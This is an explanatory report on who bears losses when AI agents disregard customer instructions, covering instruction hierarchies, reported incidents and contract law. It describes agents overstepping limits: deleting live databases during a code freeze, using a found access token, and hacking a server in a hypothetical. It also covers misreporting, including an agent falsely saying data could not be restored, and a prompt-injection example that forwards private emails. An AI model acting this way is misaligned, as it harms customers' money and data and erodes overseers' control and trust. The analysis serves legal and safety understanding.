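# Consumer protection law and AI agents that disregard customer instructions

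## What does it mean for an AI agent to disregard a customer's instruction?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as paying for a flight or deleting a file, as well as producing text. Consumer protection law consists of the statutes and court-made rules that protect people who buy goods and services for private use. This law becomes relevant when an agent does something its customer told it not to do and someone has to bear the loss. Most of the rules for deciding who pays are older than AI agents.

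*Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), lists what an agent may do beyond answering questions: break a goal into subtasks, fetch live data from other services, carry out actions such as payments, and store a memory of past dealings. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, notes that many AI assistants can already search the web, whereas an agent uses what it finds to plan and act repeatedly, completing a multi-step task with little supervision. *AI shopping agents*, from the law firm CMS, distinguishes agents that find a product and leave the human to buy it from agents that also complete the purchase. Most of the legal difficulty comes from the second kind, because no human looks at the order before payment.

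An explicit instruction is a limit, prohibition or condition that the customer stated, in words or in settings, before the agent acted. An agent disregards the instruction if it received it and then acted against it, whatever the technical cause. "Disregard" here does not imply intention.

Two invented cases illustrate this. In the flight example, a customer tells an agent to book a refundable ticket for at most $400 and to ask before paying. The agent pays $620 for a non-refundable ticket without asking. In the photo example, a customer asks an agent to free up space on a computer and tells it not to delete the family photos, but the agent deletes them. Several bodies of law treat the two losses very differently. The traveller has suffered pure economic loss, which means losing money without injury to a person or damage to property. The photo owner paid nothing but lost files with almost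 no market price.

### How an instruction reaches the agent

The customer types a sentence, but the model at the core of the agent receives it as one part of a longer input, alongside text from the companies that built the product and text the agent has picked up while working. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trains its models to rank these sources and publishes the ranking in a document called the Model Spec. In the version that OpenAI (2025) issued in October 2025, the order of authority is:

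1. Root rules, which come only from the Model Spec itself and which nobody can override. Most are prohibitions on serious harm.
2. System rules, which OpenAI sets and can vary by product or by the user's age.
3. Developer instructions, from the company that builds an application on the model.
4. User instructions, from the customer.
5. Guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can displace.
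6. Web pages, the output of tools and quoted text, which have no authority unless an instruction higher up grants them some.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged, apart from one demotion that affects customers. The rule that a model should control side effects, such as purchases, sent emails and deleted files, moved from root level to user level, so a customer can now explicitly switch it off. A customer who tells an agent to stop asking for confirmation may therefore also be giving up protection against unwanted side effects.

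The ranking puts the customer's instructions below the settings of the provider, the company that supplies the agent to the customer. Suppose a provider has configured its agent to complete purchases without interruption, and the customer asks it to check first. As written, the ranking has the agent follow the provider's setting, and the customer may never learn why, since users often cannot see developer messages. The agent has still disregarded the customer's instruction, and the customer may even have a stronger complaint than if the agent had failed at random, because the provider chose the setting.

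An instruction can also be superseded or lost during a conversation. A later message supersedes an earlier one that it contradicts, so "just book it" may cancel "ask me first". When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system shortens it, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know which parts remain in the model's input. A customer's warning about family photos may be gone from the input two hours later, when the agent starts deleting files. Deleting the photos would still count as disregarding the instruction, because the agent received it.

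Whether an agent can disregard an instruction depends largely on whether the instruction exists only as words. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how agents combine a language model, whose output varies, with ordinary code that follows fixed rules. The model selects an action, such as a click on the screen, and a tool executes it. A typed instruction can influence only the selection. A spending cap on the payment card or a restriction on changing a folder stops the action at execution, whatever the model selected. In the flight example, the $400 limit was only a typed instruction, whereas a $400 cap on the card would have made the $620 payment fail.

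The October 2025 Model Spec goes some way toward making a user's instructions enforceable. It calls for the user and model to agree on a "scope of autonomy" that sets which sub-goals the model may pursue, how much time or money it may spend, and when it must stop for approval. OpenAI recommends storing this scope in a structured record, with fields for maximum cost, latest time and permitted tools, so that the platform can check and enforce it. In its example of a business trip to London, the assistant reads back a budget of $4,000 before booking anything. The model must stay within the agreed scope even when going outside it seems better for the user.

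### Four forms of disregard

In the photo example, the agent commits a forbidden act, meaning one the customer had ruled out. The act is forbidden whether the agent deletes the photos itself or has a second agent delete them. According to Mowshowitz, the revised Model Spec adds a note that a model should not get around prohibitions through delegation or indirect action.

An agent exceeds a limit if it pays $620 for a flight when the customer set a maximum of $400. This is probably the easiest form of disregard to prove, since it only requires comparing the price with the limit, but the loss is less obvious. It is $220 if the customer takes the flight and closer to $620 if the ticket is useless to them.

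The agent in the flight example also skipped a confirmation by paying without asking, so the customer had no chance to catch the other mistakes in the order first. IMDA's central hypothetical also involves a skipped confirmation. A user, Alice, tells her agent to check with her before it makes purchases or accesses sensitive data, unless she has already authorised it. She then asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent cannot reach the document with her details because the cloud company that hosts it is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into the company's servers. The reasoning text it generated beforehand classed this as a high-impact action that required Alice's consent, then noted that she was asleep and the class might fill up. The model had plainly received the instruction. However, the lawyers who discussed the case cautioned that such text does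 not always accurately reflect what produced the action, which makes it awkward as evidence.

How often an agent should ask for approval is a design question with no clear answer. The DRCF, in a paper it says is not a statement of policy, wants clear thresholds for when an agent must seek human approval. OpenAI warns that people who are constantly asked to approve trivial steps learn to approve everything. Neither concern helps a provider whose agent skips a confirmation the customer explicitly asked for.

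An agent may also substitute a different goal for the one the customer gave it. The traveller asked for a ticket they could cancel, and the agent booked a flight without meeting that condition. The CMA is worried about a commercial version of this, in which an agent steers people toward products that earn more and suit them less. It calls this the risk that the agent is not a "faithful servant" and treats it separately from the errors that even a faithful agent makes. A customer looking at the wrong fare usually cannot tell steering from error. The difference may not matter much for a claim that the agent failed to do its job, but it matters much more to a regulator trying to establish whether a business misled people.

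### What only resembles disregard

A disappointing result can come from an ambiguous instruction rather than a disregarded one. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and finds all the files deleted. The outcome is bad and the design perhaps careless, but the user never said to keep the files. In an example from CMS, a customer asks an agent to buy a blue men's T-shirt in size XL, from any store, for between £30 and £40. An agent that pays £45 has exceeded the price limit, but one that pays £38 for a shirt that takes three weeks to arrive has not disregarded the instruction, because the customer set no delivery time.

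It may get harder to tell whether an agent is interpreting an instruction or disregarding it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 revision, says that models increasingly need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". An agent with more freedom to infer what people want also has more freedom to infer that a traveller would rather pay $620 than miss the flight. The revision includes a limit on such inferences. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, a model may raise considerations the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. Under that rule, the agent can recommend the more expensive ticket but cannot buy it. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*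 that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and the 2025 version carried the same caveat.

Third-party manipulation differs from disregard because an attacker is the culprit. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article of productivity tips without noticing a last line with an instruction to send any email containing "SSN" (US social security number) to a stranger's address. A well-behaved model asks the user about the line. A model that obeys it harms the user on the attacker's orders, and the law of fraud becomes relevant. If the customer had forbidden the agent to forward any email, the same act would also be a disregard of an instruction, and the customer could pursue the attacker as a second party, though attackers often can't be found.

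A justified refusal is the least troublesome of the behaviors that resemble disregarding an instruction. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can change. A model that declines to help make a bomb is following a hard rule. The customer goes without a service, but the agent has not spent their money or destroyed their files against their wishes. The refusal has to be open, however, because an agent that quietly does something else and reports success has substituted a different goal for the customer's.

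### Who is involved

IMDA's working group, more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, listed seven kinds of actor, from model developers to affected bystanders, and called them archetypes that one company can combine. For a consumer's claim, five matter most:

- The model developer trains the underlying model, including how well it follows instructions. It can tell the companies downstream about known gaps.
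- The provider supplies the agent to the customer. It picks the tools, writes the standing instructions, tests the result and decides whether approval steps exist. OpenAI is both developer and provider when it offers ChatGPT to the public.
- The merchant sells the ticket or the shirt, usually with no control over the agent that places the order.
- The bank or card issuer moves the money.
- The customer writes the instructions and can, in theory, watch the agent work. IMDA's group doubted how much watching anyone can expect of a non-technical user whose agent may do something unexpected at any moment.

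The list sometimes also includes makers of separate tools, such as the software that operates a browser. The AI agent itself is not on the list because it is not a legal person and so can neither owe nor pay money. Lawyers have long used "agent" for a person with authority to bind someone else, and it is an open question how far the rules for such agents apply to software.

The legal position also depends on whose agent it is. A personal agent acts for the customer toward shops, banks and others, so when it fails, the customer has to deal with both the provider whose product failed and the retailer who received an order that looked normal. UK law divides the duties between them. The law firm CMS explains that the retailer must give the buyer certain information before the order, while the provider is responsible for unfair commercial practices in how it designs and runs the agent. In the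 firm's view, an agent that gets the consumer's instructions wrong can amount to a misleading practice if it leads the average consumer to buy something they would not otherwise have bought.

A company's agent is one that a business uses to deal with its own customers. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) lists handling queries and processing refunds as typical uses. The business takes the developer's place in the hierarchy and ranks above the customer, so the agent is often right to disregard a customer's instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user orders a dealership's sales bot to sell a car for $1, and the bot should decline. Disregarding an instruction is less appropriate when the customer has a right to insist, for instance on cancelling a subscription. The CMA says that a business is responsible if an agent it uses does something illegal. The law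 firm Ashurst notes in *Free agent?* that the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover.

A business that uses an agent for its own work often falls outside consumer law. IMDA cites an incident involving one such company, whose coding agent deleted its production database. If the photos in the photo example had been a wedding photographer's stock, much of the protection would not have applied. Some businesses can negotiate protection in their contracts instead. IMDA's group imagined a company whose agent buys supplies all week and whose staff review the orders afterwards. The company negotiates a right to reverse any purchase within seven days. A consumer who clicks through standard terms has no chance to negotiate such a right, and a sole trader may have little more.

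### The bodies of law

Most of the Singapore group thought existing law, especially contract and negligence, could deal with many of these cases, but they expected consumers to struggle with proof and cost. The table lists the main legal routes in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The details vary by country, and one event can fall under several rows.

| Body of law | Question | Who can be liable | What the customer or regulator can obtain |
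|---|---|---|---|
| Contract formation and agency | Does the agent's deal bind the customer to the merchant? | Customer or merchant | The price, or release from the deal and a refund |
| Payment law | Did the customer authorise the payment? | Bank or card issuer | Return of all or most of the payment |
| Contract and warranty | Did the agent perform as the provider promised or as statute requires? | Provider | Damages, a price reduction or repeat performance |
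| Negligence | Did someone with a duty to the customer fail to take reasonable care? | Model developer, provider or a business using the agent | Damages, seldom for pure economic loss |
| Product liability | Did a defect in a product cause the harm? | Manufacturer, in some places including a software maker | Damages for injury or damaged property and, under new EU rules, some lost data |
| Unfair or deceptive practices | Did a business mislead consumers or treat them unfairly? | Provider, merchant or another business | Orders, fines and refunds, and in some places damages |

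## How often does it happen, and what harm has it done?

There is no known public count of how often AI agents disregard customers' instructions, or of how much consumers lose as a result. The evidence consists mostly of incidents that the victims made public. In the best-known incidents, an agent deleted data, and most of the victims were businesses. The best-documented case of a consumer losing money involves the purchase of a dozen eggs.

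### A purchase nobody requested

In the Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes testing Operator that February. Operator was an early OpenAI agent that controlled its own web browser and came with a $200 ChatGPT subscription. Fowler told it to look for the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, gave it his address, and logged it in to grocery delivery services that had his credit cards on file. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, it switched to another service, Instacart, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

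The eggs cost $13.19. A tip and priority, delivery, service and bag fees brought the total to $31.43. Operator then reported the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees. A customer who relied on that report would have underestimated the loss by $11.75.

Fowler asked for a search and never forbade a purchase, so Operator did not strictly disregard an explicit instruction when it made one. But OpenAI said Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase, and it did not. OpenAI acknowledged the mistake and said it was working on stricter confirmation requirements. It also said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that Fowler's case was not the only one. Fowler does not mention a refund.

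Consumer cases of this kind are hard to find even in late 2026. In October, *Your AI can shop for you*, a report by the Utah broadcaster KSL, covered a warning from Bank of America, Capital One, ING and other banks that customers may have to pay when an agent they authorised misunderstands them, but it did not name a victim. In November, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* described an imaginary shopper who opens a box and finds something they never ordered.

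Such purchases may be rare, or too small for anyone to tell a reporter about. Many people also may not let agents pay yet. KSL cites a Visa survey in which only 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments. That could change as shops build agents into their own services. KSL's reporters had already tried an Amazon tool that buys a product once its price drops low enough. The customer relies on such a tool to follow one instruction, the price, and may not be watching when it buys.

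### Deleted data

Replit sells a service for "vibe coding", which means building software by describing it to an AI agent in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried it in July 2025. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that it held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

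The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. He tried, and the restore worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced automatic separation of test databases from live ones, better restore functions and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them.

Lemkin's case is the clearest documented example of an agent disregarding an explicit instruction, and it happened more than once. When he tried to impose another freeze on 20 July, the agent broke it in their first exchange of the day. Lemkin also said he had told the agent something "eleven times in ALL CAPS", but this may not refer to the deletion, because in The Register's account the remark follows a passage about a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created.

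Lemkin was building software as a business founder, so most consumer law probably doesn't cover him. But he bought the service much as a consumer would, on a $25-a-month plan plus usage charges. Replit also promotes it to people with no coding skills, so a hobbyist could have lost a database in the same way.

In a widely reported case in April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's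 data, using an access token, a kind of password for software, that it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The backups disappeared too, and the most recent copy Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

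In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that the company later recovered everything. It had kept separate disaster backups, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway also made deletions through its programming interface reversible for 48 hours, as deletions on its website already were. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Railway replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that its setup process did not make the right choice obvious.

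It is debatable whether the PocketOS agent disregarded an explicit instruction. Nobody had told it to leave that database alone. It had general rules, some from Cursor and some from PocketOS, including an order never to guess and a ban on running destructive commands in git (a tool for tracking versions of code) unless the user asked for them. Read literally, the ban does not cover a deletion through Railway's interface. The order never to guess does, but it is so broad that almost any mistake would violate it. A customer could prove disregard more easily if the agent had violated a specific prohibition.

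Crane collected other complaints about Cursor. In one, from December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and immediately ran more commands. In another, a user asked the agent to find duplicate articles, and it deleted a dissertation and personal data. Crane was an angry customer repeating other people's stories, so these deserve less weight than his own. But he quotes a member of Cursor's team who publicly acknowledged a "critical bug" in how the product enforced its planning mode.

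### Cases from the second half of 2026

The most relevant recent report involves an explicit prohibition but is poorly verified. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported in September 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had allegedly deleted 48,218 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. The source was a Reddit post that has since disappeared. According to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, the developer had told the agent to work on a test copy: "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". The agent reportedly deleted the original files and the local version history as well.

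A better-documented loss came on 4 November, when William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of old lecture notes. By the time he returned from lunch, it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that he recovered the files through Dropbox and shared the story as a public service announcement. Neither account mentions an instruction to leave the other files alone. Most people would think a request to renumber pages implies that limit, but it is harder to prove than if he had stated it.

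Other recent deletions look more like errors. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality show. The show was a commercial production, so consumer law would not help its makers.

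The table compares the five cases with the most detail.

| Case | Explicit instruction? | Victim | Loss that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, February 2025 | No, but OpenAI required a confirmation | Consumer, testing the agent for a column | $31.43, with no refund reported |
| Replit, July 2025 | Yes, a code freeze | Business founder | Working time |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | General rules only | Small business and its customers | At least a day of disruption |
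| Claude Code, September 2026 | Yes, according to an unverified post | Developer, purpose of the project unclear | Unknown |
| Baude, November 2026 | None reported | Professor, using it on teaching materials | Working time |

None of the five incidents involves both a confirmed explicit instruction and a victim who was clearly a consumer. The flight and photo examples in the previous section are therefore still hypothetical, although every element of them has happened to somebody.

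Lemkin, Crane and Baude all recovered their data from systems that the agent had not destroyed, which limits how much harm these cases demonstrate. Their recoveries also suggest that people who keep only one copy of their files, on one computer, are most at risk. Someone whose family photos exist only on a laptop may have nobody to ask for help, whereas a company can ask its hosting provider to search its disaster backups.

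### Why agents disregard instructions

After several of these incidents, the victim asked the agent for an explanation and published the answer. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked. The PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken, which Crane called a written confession, and Claude attributed its deletion of Baude's files to its own carelessness. These answers are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model writes them afterwards in response to an upset user. Replit's agent was also wrong about whether the data could be restored, which is reason to doubt the rest of its account.

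In nearly all of these cases, the relevant limit existed only as text in the model's input, which cannot block an action the way a technical limit can. Crane concluded that such text is "advisory, not enforcing", and Lemkin found that he had no way to enforce a code freeze. The PocketOS agent had a token that could delete the database, so the rules in its prompt were the only obstacle on PocketOS's side. Railway's interface did not ask for confirmation.

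The companies' repairs fit this explanation. Replit separated test databases from live ones, and Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours. Both changes work even if the model keeps making the same mistake. But technical limits can also fail. Cursor's planning mode was supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approved its plan, but a Cursor employee acknowledged a bug in how that restriction was enforced. Switching on a safety setting is the clearest way a customer can give an instruction, so a failure there is especially hard to excuse.

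Pressure to finish the task is another likely cause. When the PocketOS agent ran into a credential problem, it searched for a token instead of reporting the problem, then deleted a volume that it had guessed belonged to the test system. Abdelwahab describes this as drift, meaning that the agent's interpretation of its task can move away from what the user asked. He adds that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. Railway has an interest in blaming agents in general rather than its own interface, but Crane's account of the events supports Abdelwahab on this point.

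Some requests also bring an agent close to an action it should not take. Fowler wanted the cheapest eggs including delivery, and the full price with fees often appears only at checkout. An agent doing that search properly may reach a page where the next click buys the eggs. This is a guess about Operator, since OpenAI did not explain the failure, but it shows why "find" and "buy" are less distinct for an agent in a browser than for a person.

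Instructions can also conflict. A user may want a job finished quickly and also want to approve every risky step, and an agent cannot satisfy both while the user is away. The PocketOS agent had a rule against guessing but lacked the information to complete its task without a guess. A ranking of sources, like the one in OpenAI's Model Spec, determines whose instruction prevails, but not what to do when one person's instructions conflict.

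An agent can also get the facts wrong while apparently trying to comply. In the Claude Code case, SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributed the loss to junctions, which are Windows folders that point to other folders. If a test copy contains a junction to the original folder, deleting something inside the copy may delete the original. Operator made a similar but harmless mistake when it looked for a cheaper internet plan for Fowler. It reported a price of $13 a month because it had missed the minus sign in front of a $13 discount. For the customer, these failures still count as disregard if the result violates an explicit instruction, but the remedy is different, because repeating the instruction in capital letters will not correct a factual mistake.

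Finally, an instruction may drop out of the model's input during a long task, as can happen when ChatGPT shortens a conversation. Fortune listed "context retention" among the weaknesses of coding agents in 2025. This cause is difficult to confirm from outside, and it fits some of the reported cases badly. The Cursor user's agent had just acknowledged the order not to run anything. Replit's agent broke the second freeze in the first exchange of the day, so the instruction had had little time to drop out, although earlier conversations may still have been taking up space in the agent's input.

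### Why incidents do not give a rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the total number of tasks. Incident reports include some of the failures but not the total. An experiment can provide both numbers because the researchers write the instructions themselves and count successful attempts as well as failures.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) is an experiment in which AI agents negotiated the prices of real consumer products, with one agent acting as the buyer and another as the seller. Its purpose was to forecast what might go wrong if consumers and businesses let agents make deals for them. In this kind of experiment, if the buyer agent has a budget, the share of negotiations in which it agrees to pay more than that budget is a simple measure of how often it disregards instructions.

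The study is limited as evidence about customers in late 2026. It dates from June 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. Most shoppers also pay posted prices rather than haggle. A price negotiation tests whether an agent exceeds a limit, but not whether it asks before paying or leaves forbidden files alone. To test for those failures, researchers would have to state a prohibition at the start of a long task, give the agent a reason to break it, and check every action until the end. To test a company's agent, they would compare its decisions with the company's written refund or cancellation policy. In either case they would need to repeat each task, because the same model can respond differently to the same request.

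Even a low failure rate can matter to someone who uses an agent often. If an agent disregards an instruction in a share *p* of its tasks, and failures are independent, the chance that a customer experiences at least one failure in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. To illustrate with invented rates, a customer who gives an agent five tasks a week has about a 23% chance of at least one failure over a year if the agent fails once per 1,000 tasks, and about a 93% chance if it fails once per 100. In practice, failures probably cluster in unusual tasks, so some customers would see many and others none. The harm from a failure also varies widely. An agent might order the wrong shirt, which the shop takes back, or lose a customer's dissertation.

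The known incidents are a poor sample for estimating how often this happens or how much harm it does. Fowler had a newspaper column, Lemkin was posting about his project every day, Crane asked reporters to contact him, and Baude is a well-known law professor. A customer who overpays by $20 usually has no audience and little reason to look for one. But the press prefers dramatic cases, and some of them, such as the one in the deleted Reddit post, may be exaggerated or untrue.

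Databases of AI incidents have these problems too because they rely on public reports, and they add a few of their own. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that mentions "significant data loss". Railway says it recovered all the data, and the AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, mentions the recovery in its entry on the same event. Anyone who added up losses from the OECD summary would count a permanent loss that did not occur.

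The companies that run agents are much better placed to measure the problem. A provider can often compare what a customer typed with what the agent did, and it can see when a purchase went through without confirmation. OpenAI evidently knew in early 2025 that Operator sometimes skipped confirmations, but it gave no number in its statement to Fowler. Until providers publish such figures, a consumer who complains about one unwanted purchase will struggle to show whether the agent failed once or fails regularly.

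## Is the customer bound by a deal the agent was told not to make?

A customer usually has to honour a deal that their agent made against instructions if the merchant could not have known about those instructions. In the flight example, the airline received an ordinary order with valid card details. The traveller had told the agent, but not the airline, about the $400 limit, the refundable fare and the confirmation. The $620 contract therefore probably stands, and the traveller has to seek compensation from the provider or a refund through the bank. Most exceptions depend on what the airline knew.

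### Software as a tool

An AI agent is not a legal person, so the law generally treats it as a tool and attributes its actions to the person using it, as it would with a fax machine.

In the United States, the main statute on this point is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted. It calls such software an "electronic agent", but according to its official comments the software is a tool, and whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed what they did, and an electronic agent can also form a contract with a human. The intention that contract law requires comes from programming and using the machine, so the customer cannot escape the contract just by proving that they never saw the order.

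Section 14 leaves open what happens when software departs from its user's instructions. One example in the comments is a computer that orders goods in response to stock levels "within particular parameters", and those orders count as its owner's. An order outside those parameters is a harder case. The drafters also expected that software might one day learn from experience and modify its own instructions, and left courts free to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly. A lawyer for the traveller could use both points, but neither explains why the airline should pay for a failure of the traveller's software.

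UK law probably leads to the same result. Coyle writes in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that a purchase ordinarily binds a consumer who authenticated the payment. Coyle argues that an agent that chooses an upgrade by itself has usually performed its service badly rather than committed fraud, which suggests that the customer's claim is against the provider.

The tool rule is practical because the airline cannot read the traveller's conversation with the agent, whereas the traveller chose the agent and could have set a spending limit on the card. If private instructions could cancel a sale, merchants could not rely on any order from an agent. The rule fits less well when customers have little control over the tool. The traveller did not write the agent's software, cannot inspect it and may not know that the provider's settings override their own.

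### Could the rules for human agents apply instead?

Under the law of agency, a human agent has actual authority to do what the principal (the person they act for) has permitted. An agent has apparent authority if the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. If the traveller had sent a human assistant with the same instructions, the assistant would have had no actual authority to buy the $620 ticket. The traveller would have to pay only if the assistant had apparent authority, or if the traveller later accepted the purchase, for instance by taking the flight.

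Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, applies this reasoning to AI agents under European civil law. On this view, merchants generally cannot enforce a purchase that went beyond the customer's clear instructions, unless the agent had apparent authority. But Rida also describes an AI agent as a technical means of expressing someone's will, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion because a means of expression has no authority to exceed. If it misstates what the customer wants, the law of mistake normally determines who bears the consequences.

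Apparent authority is also an awkward fit, because it assumes that the outsider knows an agent is involved. If the software fills in the airline's web form under the traveller's name, the airline thinks it is dealing with the traveller. A court could decide that handing over card details and a login creates enough of an appearance of authority, in which case the traveller would have to pay, as under the tool rule. If the court instead required the airline to have believed that an agent had authority, the airline would lose the sale because of an intermediary it could not detect. With a human agent, the airline could sue the agent for claiming authority they did not have. It cannot sue software, and the software's provider never told the airline that the traveller had given permission.

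The analogy would help customers most if merchants could see the agent's limits. Rida points out that the EU's digital identity wallet could carry a statement that an agent may spend up to €100 for a particular person, and that a merchant could check this online. A merchant that accepted a €150 order despite such a statement could hardly argue that the agent appeared to have authority.

### When a company's agent promises too much

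Authority also matters when a company's agent offers a customer more than the company allowed. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a small UK business whose chatbot reportedly gave a customer 80% off an order worth thousands of pounds after the customer spent an hour talking it into the discount. The ordering system did not accept the chatbot's coupon code, so the customer paid a deposit and put the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

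Hinojosa argues that apparent authority should oblige businesses to honour their chatbots' promises, because the company presents the chatbot as its official customer service and customers cannot tell which promises it has permission to make. The doctrine fits this case better than the flight example, because the company did put the chatbot in front of the public to speak for it. The argument is convincing for a customer who asks about a refund policy and gets a plausible answer, as in the Canadian case against Air Canada, although the customer there won on different legal grounds. It is less convincing for the 80% discount. Apparent authority protects only a reasonable belief, and after an hour of haggling and a rejected code, the customer had good reason to doubt the offer.

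The tool rule may be stricter on companies than agency law. According to Astris Law's *When Your AI Agent Gets It Wrong, Who Carries the Can?* (2026), Australian law probably treats a company's AI agents as part of its systems, so the company cannot disown them as it might disown an employee who acted without authority. But a customer who knows that an offer is a mistake cannot hold the company to it. In the *Digilandmall* case, for example, Singapore's courts refused to enforce orders for printers listed at S$66 instead of S$3,854, because the buyers knew the price was wrong.

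### The right to undo an error

Section 10 of UETA gives individuals a right to undo some mistakes in automated deals. It covers a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as an airline's booking site, if the site gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. After learning of the error, the person must promptly tell the other side that they did not intend the deal and take reasonable steps to return what they received, without having used or benefited from it. A merchant's terms cannot remove this right. State codes, such as the Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, reproduce the rule almost word for word.

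The drafters had in mind someone who types 1,000 instead of 100. The traveller made no such error, and the software that went wrong was their own, not the airline's. According to the official comments, an error by an electronic agent is a system error, which this right does not cover. Even if the agent's error counted as the traveller's, the airline's site probably showed a confirmation page before payment, and the comments give such a page as an example of a sufficient safeguard. The rule encourages merchants to build confirmation pages, but an agent can click through them without a human reading them.

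Another part of section 10, which may become more useful, applies when both sides agreed to use a security procedure for detecting changes or errors and only one side followed it. That side can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. Suppose the traveller and the airline had agreed to check every order against a digitally signed spending limit. If the traveller's side supplied the limit and the airline skipped the check, the traveller would have a good argument for undoing the $620 purchase. Without such an agreement, the general law of mistake applies.

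### Mistake and *Quoine*

The leading case on mistakes in automated contracts is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, after it failed to make necessary changes to several critical systems, its software closed some customers' positions and placed orders for them to buy ether, a cryptocurrency, at the best available price. The exchange had few offers at the time, and the orders matched with those of B2C2, a trading company whose algorithm was offering ether for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. A majority of four judges upheld the finding that Quoine was liable, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

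The court applied the ordinary law of unilateral mistake, meaning a mistake by only one side. At common law, such a mistake makes a contract void if it concerns a fundamental term and the other side actually knew about it. Singapore courts can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known about the mistake, but only if that side also behaved unconscionably. The court noted doubt in the English authorities about whether this second rule exists in English law.

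The algorithms in *Quoine* were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The court therefore judged B2C2's knowledge by what its programmer knew, from the time of programming until the contract. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the offer, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. It found that he was not. He had set the extreme price partly to keep the software running when other prices were missing.

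The traveller would probably fail before a court considered what the airline knew, because the mistake has to concern a term of the contract. Quoine's customers had assumed that the exchange would work properly, which the court classed as a mistake about the circumstances of the trades, not their terms. In the court's illustration, B tells A a falsehood, and A therefore accepts C's offer at a price A would otherwise have refused. The contract between A and C stands as long as C neither knew about the falsehood nor took part in it. In the flight example, A is the traveller, B is the provider of the agent and C is the airline. The airline charged the $620 fare it advertised, so the traveller was mistaken about the agent's reliability rather than a term of the contract.

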